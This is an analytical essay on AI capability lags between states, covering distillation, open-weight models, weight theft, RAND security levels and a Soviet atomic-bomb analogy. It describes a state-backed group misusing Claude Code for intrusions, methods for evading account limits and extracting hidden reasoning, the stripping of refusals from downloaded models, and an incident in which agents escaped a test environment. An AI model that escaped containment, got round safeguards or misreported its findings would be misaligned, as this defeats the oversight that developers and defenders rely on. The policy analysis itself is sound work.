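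Finding flaws faster may shorten the whole job very little. Suppose finding the flaws takes one of the nine months, writing and testing the fixes takes two, and installing them takes six. An AI model that found every flaw instantly would reduce D only from nine months to eight. Halving the installation time would save three months, but installation speed depends on maintenance schedules, spare equipment and staff. Public figures on installation time are much scarcer than counts of flaws found, so any single value of D is partly a guess.

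Publishing a fix can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Anthropic tested this with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Zhipu's model. Researchers gave it public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw, and it combined the two into a working attack. The work took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40. Someone whose browser updates itself overnight might be safe from such an attack, but a hospital that waits three months to update its equipment is still exposed. A national lead of four or seven months does not protect the hospital against attacks on flaws that are already public.

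### Biology

Biological defences often take years to build. Toner's examples include vaccines that work against many strains of flu, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, factories that can quickly increase production, and better outbreak detection. If such a programme takes 36 months, a four-month lag leaves 32 months of exposure and a seven-month lag leaves 29. The three extra months reduce exposure by about 9%, compared with 60% for a defence that takes nine months to build. However, a biological attacker still has to do laboratory work after getting the model's help, which gives defenders some time they don't have against software attacks.

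Toner argued in 2025 that work on countermeasures should begin at once. OpenAI had just said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The British government has since said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its announcement of AISI's first report on AI trends, that AI systems now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before.

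The evidence about followers' models is much thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is some evidence about the model's safeguards but very little about its skill. DeepSeek-R1's high score on a virology exam is evidence of knowledge, but the exam involved no laboratory work. AISI cautions against applying its four-to-seven-month estimate outside cyber.

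By late 2026, more than 18 months had passed since OpenAI's warning, longer than any published estimate of China's general lag. If Chinese models are no further behind in biology than they are in general, an open-weight model with the ability OpenAI described probably exists already. In that case, the lead over China in that capability has already run out, and a three-year programme of countermeasures begun on the day of the warning would be only a little over half finished.

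Some biological defences are quicker to put in place. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile masks and other protective equipment. A lead of several months could make a real difference to these measures if governments paid for them at the start.

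## Downloading, using and distilling other countries' models

A follower can gain a dangerous capability without building or stealing a frontier model. It can download an open-weight model, use the leader's closed models through ordinary accounts, or train its own model on those models' answers. These routes differ in how quickly they provide the capability and what the follower still lacks afterwards.

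### Downloading

A state with no frontier laboratory can limit its lag to that of the best open-weight model, plus the time needed to adapt the model. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. An intelligence service that needed another month to install such a model, remove its refusals and connect it to the service's own tools would be five to eight months behind.

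Removing a downloaded model's refusals is cheap. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated American companies' use of Chinese models and announced their findings in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). In the foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee published with the findings, the two chairmen write that a few thousand dollars' worth of compute is enough to strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3. Improving a model at a task takes more, including the kind of chips and specialists Zhipu used to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

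In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for penetration testing (simulated attacks that reveal a network's weaknesses), running on a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, the attacker did not need a frontier model, although one case can't show how much the AI contributed and how much the banks' own defences were at fault.

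A state that relies on downloaded models still needs chips to run them and depends on foreign developers for new ones. Beijing has reportedly already discussed limiting foreign access. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, expects the Communist Party to become uneasy at some point about publishing models that could be turned against it. He said this in the summer of 2026 on *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute. If every developer stopped publishing weights, the states that download them would keep the models they had, but a state that was four months behind would be 16 months behind a year later unless it could improve the old model itself.

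### American companies that download Chinese models

The leader's companies download the follower's models too. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that American customers requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren takes this figure from the House investigation in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). OpenRouter's customers shop around among models, so they may not be typical. But the figure leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines.

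Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The companies told lawmakers that they chose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

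The chairmen compare this with the spread of equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison fits the risk of dependence better than the risk of sabotage. Uren finds the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" because it mostly warns that ordinary tests may miss hidden problems, which is true of any model. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all model output as untrusted.

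Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The committees want the government to support American open-weight models as an alternative, and Uren agrees. That would reduce dependence on China, but if the American models were closer to the frontier than the Chinese ones, Iran and North Korea could download them too, and their lag would shrink.

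### Using the leader's models through accounts

An operator with an account on the leader's best public model does not lag behind that model until its developer detects and removes them. The clearest public case is a spying campaign described in Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic said with high confidence that the group behind the campaign, which it called GTG-1002, was sponsored by the Chinese state.

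The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

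Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for about ten days, and banned the accounts as it found them. The main evidence is Anthropic's own report, which did not include the technical traces that other defenders would need to check it. Still, the case shows why a national lag can be misleading. Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average in those years, but GTG-1002 used an American model.

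This kind of access is fragile because the company that runs the model can monitor an account, refuse its requests, and close it in the middle of an operation. A careful intelligence service might not want to send its list of targets through an American company's servers. The United States would probably try hardest to cut off access during a war, when it would be most valuable. For intelligence work and wartime use, an older model on the service's own machines could be more useful than a newer one it has to rent.

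Access was limited further in 2026 by the vetting of users for Mythos and Daybreak and by a temporary ban in June on foreign users of one Anthropic model. Chhabra described the government's position that summer: developers should offer frontier models with fewer safeguards only to users they know and trust, and widely available models need strong safeguards that the government itself tests. Such a policy makes ordinary account holders lag behind vetted users. If a company restricts a model to vetted users for four months before selling an equally good one to everybody, a spy with an ordinary account has to wait four months.

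Limits based on a customer's location are easier to evade. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September, describes the methods. Grey-market resellers, known as "transfer stations", pass on requests and hide where they come from. Companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. If the American company blocks one route, software switches to another.

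Chinese developers have also used the same access for ordinary work. The agencies accuse MiniMax of using Claude Code to write and improve its software, and of trying to trick it into treating itself as a MiniMax product. In September, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of sending some of their customers' requests to Claude, according to The Korea Times. If so, some customers who praised a Chinese model may have been reading Claude's answers.

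### How outputs become training data

Distillation lets a follower keep some of what it learns from the leader's model even after losing access to it. The follower usually starts with a model it has already pretrained on an enormous body of text to learn general language and knowledge. It collects questions in areas where that model is weak and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. It throws out bad answers, such as programs that don't run, and trains its own model, called the student, to reproduce the remaining answers.

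Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]

where p(y₁) is the probability the student gives to the answer's first token after reading the question, p(y₂) is the probability it gives to the second token after reading the question and the first token, and so on. With natural logarithms, a token to which the student gives a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the loss. Once the student gives it 90%, it adds only 0.1. Over many thousands of answers, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

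A record of the teacher's reasoning is more useful than a bare answer because the student can learn the intermediate steps. Developers of closed models therefore hide much of the reasoning, and followers try to extract it. Distillation also appeals to followers because of its cost. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can save a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly. His remark appears in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026). For the same article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

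### Why the student stays behind

The student is trained to answer exactly as the teacher does, so imitation alone brings it towards the teacher's level but not beyond it. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported training a smaller open model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model of the same size that practised by trial and error without a teacher solved 47%.

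A student model can still outperform its teacher at some tasks. The follower can keep only the teacher's correct answers, combine the strengths of several teachers, or add its own training afterwards. The American agencies say Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each American model. However, to lead in every area, a follower would need a source of progress other than the leader's answers.

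Distillation also takes time, and it can start only when the follower can query the teacher model. Nathan Lambert thinks American laboratories have better internal models, which outsiders cannot query. But the delay after a release can be short. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic published its technical description of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about five weeks. That was enough time for the data to influence the last stages of K3's training, but almost certainly not enough to affect the pretraining of such a large model.

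The amount of data extracted also suggests that distillation supplements pretraining rather than replacing it. The agencies say that six Chinese companies extracted "billions of tokens". DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion would be less than a thousandth of one model's pretraining data. A small amount of data can matter a great deal in post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model at particular tasks. But as Chhabra points out, companies that copy a model this way still need chips.

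Much of post-training now consists of practice in environments, which developers build from sets of tasks and software that scores each attempt. The model learns from its successful attempts. Lambert points out in Interconnects that a company can't simply distill these environments or the systems that run them at scale. But it can sometimes buy them, and closing fraudulent accounts would not affect that trade. He reports that American data companies sell to Chinese laboratories, possibly including some of the same environments that American developers use. The House committees also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

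A teacher model's refusals also limit what a student model can learn from it, and The Decoder tentatively attributes K3's weakness at hacking to this. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building browser attacks, even though Anthropic had never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Zhipu may have distilled general programming skill that helped, but it probably had to develop much of the hacking ability itself. Stopping distillation might therefore lengthen China's lag in cyber ability less than its lag in general ability.

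### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

Chhabra said on the Stanford podcast that the United States was six to nine months ahead, and that without distillation the lead would probably be closer to 18 months. On his figures, distillation saves Chinese developers nine to 12 months. He gave no calculation, and his employer has a commercial interest in stronger action against companies that copy its models. Sasha Baker, who holds the same post at OpenAI, put the lead at about six months and thought China would have very capable models even without distillation. Saif Khan estimated that a lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which implies that distillation saves at most about six months.

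American officials have made broader claims without estimating the effect in months. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese groups of "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

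The three agencies went further in September, calling distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development. They based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't show how good the resulting models would have been without distillation. Measuring that would require something like training the same model with and without the American data and comparing the results.

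Some details in the advisory are also wrong or unclear. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the 12 models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates can't be right as written. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for others to use and adapt.

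The House committees concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities taken from American models. They had classified briefings, but they also relied on the September advisory, so their conclusion is not fully independent of it. The companies that gave them documents were users of Chinese models, so the committees are a better source on why American firms adopt those models than on how Chinese laboratories train them.

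There is less public evidence for these claims than their confident wording might suggest. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, a figure repeated in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Outsiders do not have the Anthropic records behind that count. Anyone can observe that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes somewhat like Claude Fable, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations regards as a further sign of distillation. However, a model could pick up some of these habits from the large amount of Claude-written text on the internet.

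Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A better architecture and distilled data could both have helped. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander". In September the commerce ministry denied the new charges and added that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, an American official told Reuters.

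Lambert doubts that distillation is the major factor and gives more weight to Zhipu's skill, close ties to Tsinghua University and quick releases. Zhipu attributes GLM-5.3's gains to more practice environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. The agencies say that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. The two accounts are compatible, because a model that has learned reasoning from another model can then improve more through practice.

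Chinese laboratories probably distilled American companies' models on a large scale, judging by the records those companies describe. How much they gained is much less certain. The estimate of eighteen months is an insider's guess, and it may be too high, because there is evidence that Chinese laboratories are skilled in their own right.

### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

The September advisory asked American companies to check customers' identities more carefully and look for accounts that don't behave like an ordinary person's, such as ones that run around the clock. It also recommended making a model's answers less useful to anyone trying to copy the model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including limiting the depth of reasoning, varying the style of answers and quietly sending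 suspected distillers to a weaker model. A company that suspected the wrong customer would give an honest user worse answers without telling them.

In October, Anthropic introduced new safeguards, including "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing a conversation's history. Such editing had been a way to draw out hidden reasoning. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Lambert had complained in August that American laboratories were slow to fix this weakness and were asking the government for help instead.

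The government relied more on threats than on penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in April to authorise sanctions on companies responsible for distillation attacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, but Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation. Uren had doubted in May, in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), that the official plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

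Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which had been expected that month, was behind schedule. The story, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relied on unnamed sources. One said new chip restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The effects of the two policies are hard to separate. A new American rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would be felt sooner, because they affect the post-training of interim models, while limits on computing power would affect the pretraining of flagships. GLM-5.5 was already due in November, when the data-centre rule had barely taken effect, so the rule probably doesn't explain the whole delay. Lost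 access to American models may explain some of it, but developers also miss deadlines for ordinary reasons.

Even if Chhabra is right, stopping distillation would not immediately produce an 18-month lag, because Chinese developers would keep the models and data they already have. If they then made no progress, the lag would take nine to 12 months to reach 18 months. If they advanced at half the leader's pace, it would take 18 to 24 months. By early December, about two months after Anthropic introduced its new safeguards, even a complete standstill would have added only about two months to China's lag, which is less than the difference between published estimates of the lag.

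## Stealing a finished model

A follower that distills the leader's model gets an imitation of it but not its weights, whereas a follower that steals the weights gets the model itself. American officials sometimes blur this distinction. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios both described distillation as "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

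A thief with the weights could run the model on private machines, where the developer could not see the requests, refuse them or close the account. Anthropic was able to ban the spying group GTG-1002 because it was using Claude on Anthropic's own service. A thief could also remove the model's refusals, train it further on secret data and read the reasoning that developers hide from customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also points out that thieves don't face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy models safely.

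A follower that steals a model also avoids having to train one, which matters most to a country short of chips. In comments to investors that leaked in July, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. A company in his position could get a frontier model by theft, but its chip shortage would still limit how many copies it could run.

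A thief can't tell from the weights how the developer produced them. He still lacks the training data, the code, the practice environments and the staff who know which experiments failed, so he can't simply produce the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this know-how is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. Someone can give part of it away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. RAND therefore considers it harder to protect than weights. It may also stay useful for longer, since a method that halves the cost of training can help with every later model.

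### What one theft is worth

Suppose a follower is eight months behind and steals the leader's newest model on 1 January. Its lag falls to zero that day. The leader keeps improving, so by 1 March the stolen model is two months behind. If the follower's own developers continue at their old pace, they reach the stolen model's level on 1 September, when the follower is again eight months behind.

| Months after the first theft | Lag without theft | Lag after one theft | Lag with a theft every four months |
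|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

One theft cuts the average lag over those eight months from eight months to four. A theft every four months would keep the average at two months for as long as the thefts continued.

Doubling the lag makes a single theft four times as valuable, because the follower jumps twice as far and the benefit lasts twice as long. If the lag is τ months, a theft initially reduces it by τ months, and this reduction shrinks to zero over the next τ months. On a graph, the reduction forms a triangle with an area of τ²/2, which is 8 for a four-month lag and 32 for an eight-month lag. Chip controls or a crackdown on distillation could therefore make theft more attractive if they slowed China down.

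Delays in using the stolen model reduce its value, especially when the lag is short. If the thief needs a month to get the model working, the total benefit falls by about a quarter with an eight-month lag and by almost half with a four-month lag. A state that depends on downloaded models also gains less from theft when good open-weight models are available. If the best open-weight model is five months behind the best closed one, stealing the closed one gives such a state at most five months with a better model than it could download.

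The benefit could last longer than in the simple case. The stolen model might speed up the follower's own research, or the follower might train it further, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.2 to make GLM-5.3. The thief might also take a model that the leader has finished but not released. If the leader holds its models back for three months and the follower releases its own immediately, a public lag of eight months means a real lag of 11. Stealing the unreleased model would then be worth nearly twice as much as in the simple case (60.5 compared with 32).

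Theft also takes away defenders' preparation time. If they need nine months to prepare for a new capability and expect the follower to be eight months behind, they expect one month of exposure. If the follower steals the model on the day the leader finishes it, the defenders are exposed for all nine months, and they might not know it because a theft can go undetected.

### RAND's security levels

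Discussions of weight theft usually start from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It describes 38 distinct methods of attack in nine categories. *Picking AI's Brain*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarises the categories. An attacker might run unauthorised code by exploiting a flaw that the developer has not fixed or that only the attacker knows about, or might use stolen passwords and other credentials. Other categories include physical break-ins, tampering by suppliers and the recruitment of staff.

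Nevo and colleagues estimate how feasible each attack would be for different kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and then set out five levels of security. The company Irregular, whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report, gives an overview of the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker explains that level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target.

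Even level 5 does not guarantee that a model's weights are safe from theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber services. Those services have extensive resources and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. Nevo and colleagues thought defending against them would require isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

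Limiting the speed of outgoing connections makes a model harder to steal because its weights take up so much space. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. A thief could copy them all in 25 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte per second. If the only connection out carried a megabyte per second, the transfer would take 17 days, and security staff would have much longer to notice it. But 1.5 terabytes fits on a portable hard drive, so the developer also has to control physical access to the machines.

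### Security in 2025 and 2026

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Hackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways, such as by getting into Microsoft's email systems. The accusations American agencies published in April and September 2026 were about distillation. This is only modest evidence that the weights of the best models have not been stolen, because a careful intelligence service would try to hide a theft and a victim might not want to announce one.

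Some developers have promised to secure their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitments. Those promises correspond roughly to RAND's level 3, but Chinese intelligence is a more capable opponent than a crime syndicate. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said that no laboratory publicly states its level of security. He also said that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' laptops, although he expected laboratories to keep them in data centres more often.

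The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a further warning. OpenAI's agents carried it out after escaping from a test environment, which shows that a leading laboratory can be wrong about how well it has isolated a system. The incident doesn't show that anyone could have taken OpenAI's weights, because a company doesn't keep its most valuable files in a test environment.

People are another weak point. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that states are seeking access to American AI by recruiting insiders and by getting operatives hired remotely under false pretences. Ordinary background checks may not catch them. The paper describes extending government security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or borrowing parts of the clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence. It also cites RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access.

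Developers could make some security improvements quickly if they coordinated, but closing the remaining gaps would require substantial spending on hardware, software, staff and buildings. No theft of model weights has been confirmed, so the best-documented case of what a follower gains from theft is the Soviet atomic bomb.

### What Soviet spies supplied

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. Soviet spies had been reporting on the Western work since 1941. Russia later declassified much of the record, so historians can compare what the spies sent with how Soviet scientists used it.

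The first important theft had little immediate effect. In October 1941 Moscow received a secret British report which concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible and would need about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the Stanford historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives two reasons for the delay. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942 and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

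The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. He explained that plutonium atoms split spontaneously at a high rate, so a simple bomb that fired two pieces of plutonium together would go off too early. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test and had not known about this problem. The solution was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. In June 1945 Fuchs sent a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied its design.

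Copying the bomb design still took a great deal of work. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995, wrote that the Soviet designers had to check everything themselves because they couldn't be sure Fuchs's description was reliable. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, was not allowed to tell most of his colleagues where the information came from, and many of them credited him with remarkable intuition.

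The Soviet Union also needed uranium, reactors and factories. Holloway cites official figures that more than 600,000 people were involved in the project in 1951, about half of them in mining or prospecting for uranium. Kurchatov had hoped to have a bomb in 1947, but problems shut down the plutonium reactor for a year. He estimated that a hundred tons of uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found in a German town in 1945 saved them a year on their first experimental reactor.

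### How many years the spies saved

Most estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project are two years or less. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the project, told an interviewer that it saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reported some estimates of about two years. A Carnegie Corporation profile of the historian David Holloway (1995) says he believes it saved months or even years. The profile also quotes the judgement of Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, that espionage let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

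In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) doubts that anyone can put a reliable number on how much spying helped the Soviet bomb project. In his replies to readers, he points out that Soviet scientists redid all the work independently and that most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium. The spies supplied some information about how to produce them, but the Soviet Union had to work out most of it for itself.

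If espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, its lag would have been five to six years without it, so the spies shortened the lag by a fifth to a third. That is a large gain, but a follower with the chips to run stolen weights could gain far more from them.

Later Soviet weapons depended much less on theft. The second bomb, tested in September 1951, yielded 38 kilotons, nearly twice as much as the first. Work on the hydrogen bomb went better without stolen information. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept, and Moscow gave it to a group under Yakov Zeldovich but not to a second group under Igor Tamm. The concept was unworkable, but Soviet scientists did not completely abandon it until early 1954. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, came up with a different design, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1953.

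The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable type in November 1955. Holloway believes Soviet scientists found the idea behind their bomb for themselves. The lag had fallen from four years for the atomic bomb to three, even though the Soviet scientists had no stolen design that worked. Holloway doesn't call the achievement fully independent, because competition with the United States drove it. Stalin approved the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme within weeks of President Truman's announcement of the American one.

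### The estimate of 1953

American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet bomb much later than it came. The 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA repeated the projection on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, attributes the mistake largely to analysts' underestimate of Soviet uranium. They relied on pre-war geological surveys that showed little usable ore in the Soviet Union, and they used the American project to estimate how long the work should take. They thought the ore shortage cancelled out any help from German scientists or espionage.

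They had evidence to the contrary. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of extremely pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity is used to extract uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Analysts decided that a programme of that size was impossible because the known uranium reserves couldn't support it.

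The 1948 estimate also reported, apparently correctly, that Soviet leaders had been seriously worried the previous summer about the project's slow progress. Kurchatov was behind schedule, but the schedule was so ambitious that he could miss it by two years and still surprise Washington.

Access to more secrets did not improve the forecasts. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and in late 1945 he suggested that the Soviet Union might need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. Physicists who knew less about the uranium guessed about five. Gordin says in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves was right about the industrial obstacles but underestimated how ruthlessly Stalin would direct the Soviet economy to overcome them. He adds that people who predicted in 1945 that it would take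 five years were still predicting another five in 1949.

Anyone who estimates China's progress from its known stock of chips could make a similar mistake, because even an accurate count of those chips may leave out smuggled chips, rented data centres or a stolen model.

### What the monopoly won

For four years no other country could attack the United States with an atomic bomb. The monopoly was much less useful for getting concessions from Stalin. Holloway writes that Soviet policy was to build a bomb as quickly as possible and, meanwhile, to deny the United States any diplomatic advantage by showing that Moscow could not be intimidated. Stalin told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the United States still had the only bombs.

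The monopoly also did not produce an agreement to control nuclear weapons. Peierls writes that Stalin suspected the American proposal for international control was a way to make the monopoly permanent. The United States chose not to use its lead for a preventive war. It had demobilised after 1945, and its stockpile was small at first. According to a report Holloway saw, a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory concluded that even the thousand or so bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have let it win a war against the Soviet Union.

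It is harder to know what Stalin would have done without an American nuclear monopoly. He raised tensions but avoided war. Fear of the bomb may have been part of the reason, although Holloway stresses that Stalin did not expect a war in the short term anyway. The monopoly may therefore have restrained him somewhat, but we can't tell how much from the historical record.

The end of the American nuclear monopoly had a clearer effect on American policy. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, links it to NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that called for a large military build-up. The United States kept its lead in numbers for years afterwards. Holloway thinks the Soviet stockpile was only about a tenth the size of the American one for most of the 1950s.

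### Why weights are different

Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can copy it at almost no cost. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union instructions for building a bomb, but it still had to make the plutonium. Ord (2022) breaks the route to a plutonium bomb into steps that include acquiring uranium and graphite, building and operating a reactor, separating the plutonium and developing implosion. The equivalent steps for an AI model are already complete when its weights exist. A thief can also check that the model works by running it, whereas Khariton's team spent years verifying Fuchs's design.

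The Soviet case is a better guide to the theft of training methods than to the theft of a finished model. Training methods, like Fuchs's drawings, are useful only to a country with the skilled people and industry to apply them. If Liang stole every method used at OpenAI, he would still have 16,000 chips when he needed 200,000.

A stolen model also becomes obsolete much faster than a stolen bomb design. In 1949, the Soviet Union's copy of the 1945 bomb could destroy a city as well as the original. A four-year-old AI model would be of little use in a contest against current ones, and even an eight-month-old model may lose. For threshold risks, however, a stolen model stays just as dangerous until defences improve.

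Theft of a model is also harder to detect than a nuclear test. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet explosion, and Truman announced it less than a month later. An intelligence service that ran a stolen model on its own machines would leave no comparable trace. The theft of atomic secrets was also hard to detect. Wellerstein notes that Groves's security officers tapped phones and read mail but caught none of the spies at Los Alamos, who were mostly doing their normal jobs. One of them, the engineer Oscar Seborer, remained unknown to the public for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019). The design he helped to steal was obsolete by then, but a stolen AI model could become obsolete before anyone had finished investigating the theft.

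## Computing power and the number of copies a follower can run

If two countries have the same model but one has ten times the chips, that country can run ten times as many copies. A follower can therefore catch up in capability and still be far behind in how much work its AI can do.

Suppose the leader has a million AI chips and the follower has 100,000. Each chip can run five agents (copies of the model that carry out tasks on their own) at once. The table shows what each country could do if it used all its chips for one purpose at a time. In the second row, each country wants to check 100,000 programs for flaws in one day. In the third, each AI research experiment uses 1,000 chips for three days.

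| Use of the chips | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working at once | 5,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Hours of reasoning per program | 1,200 | 120 |
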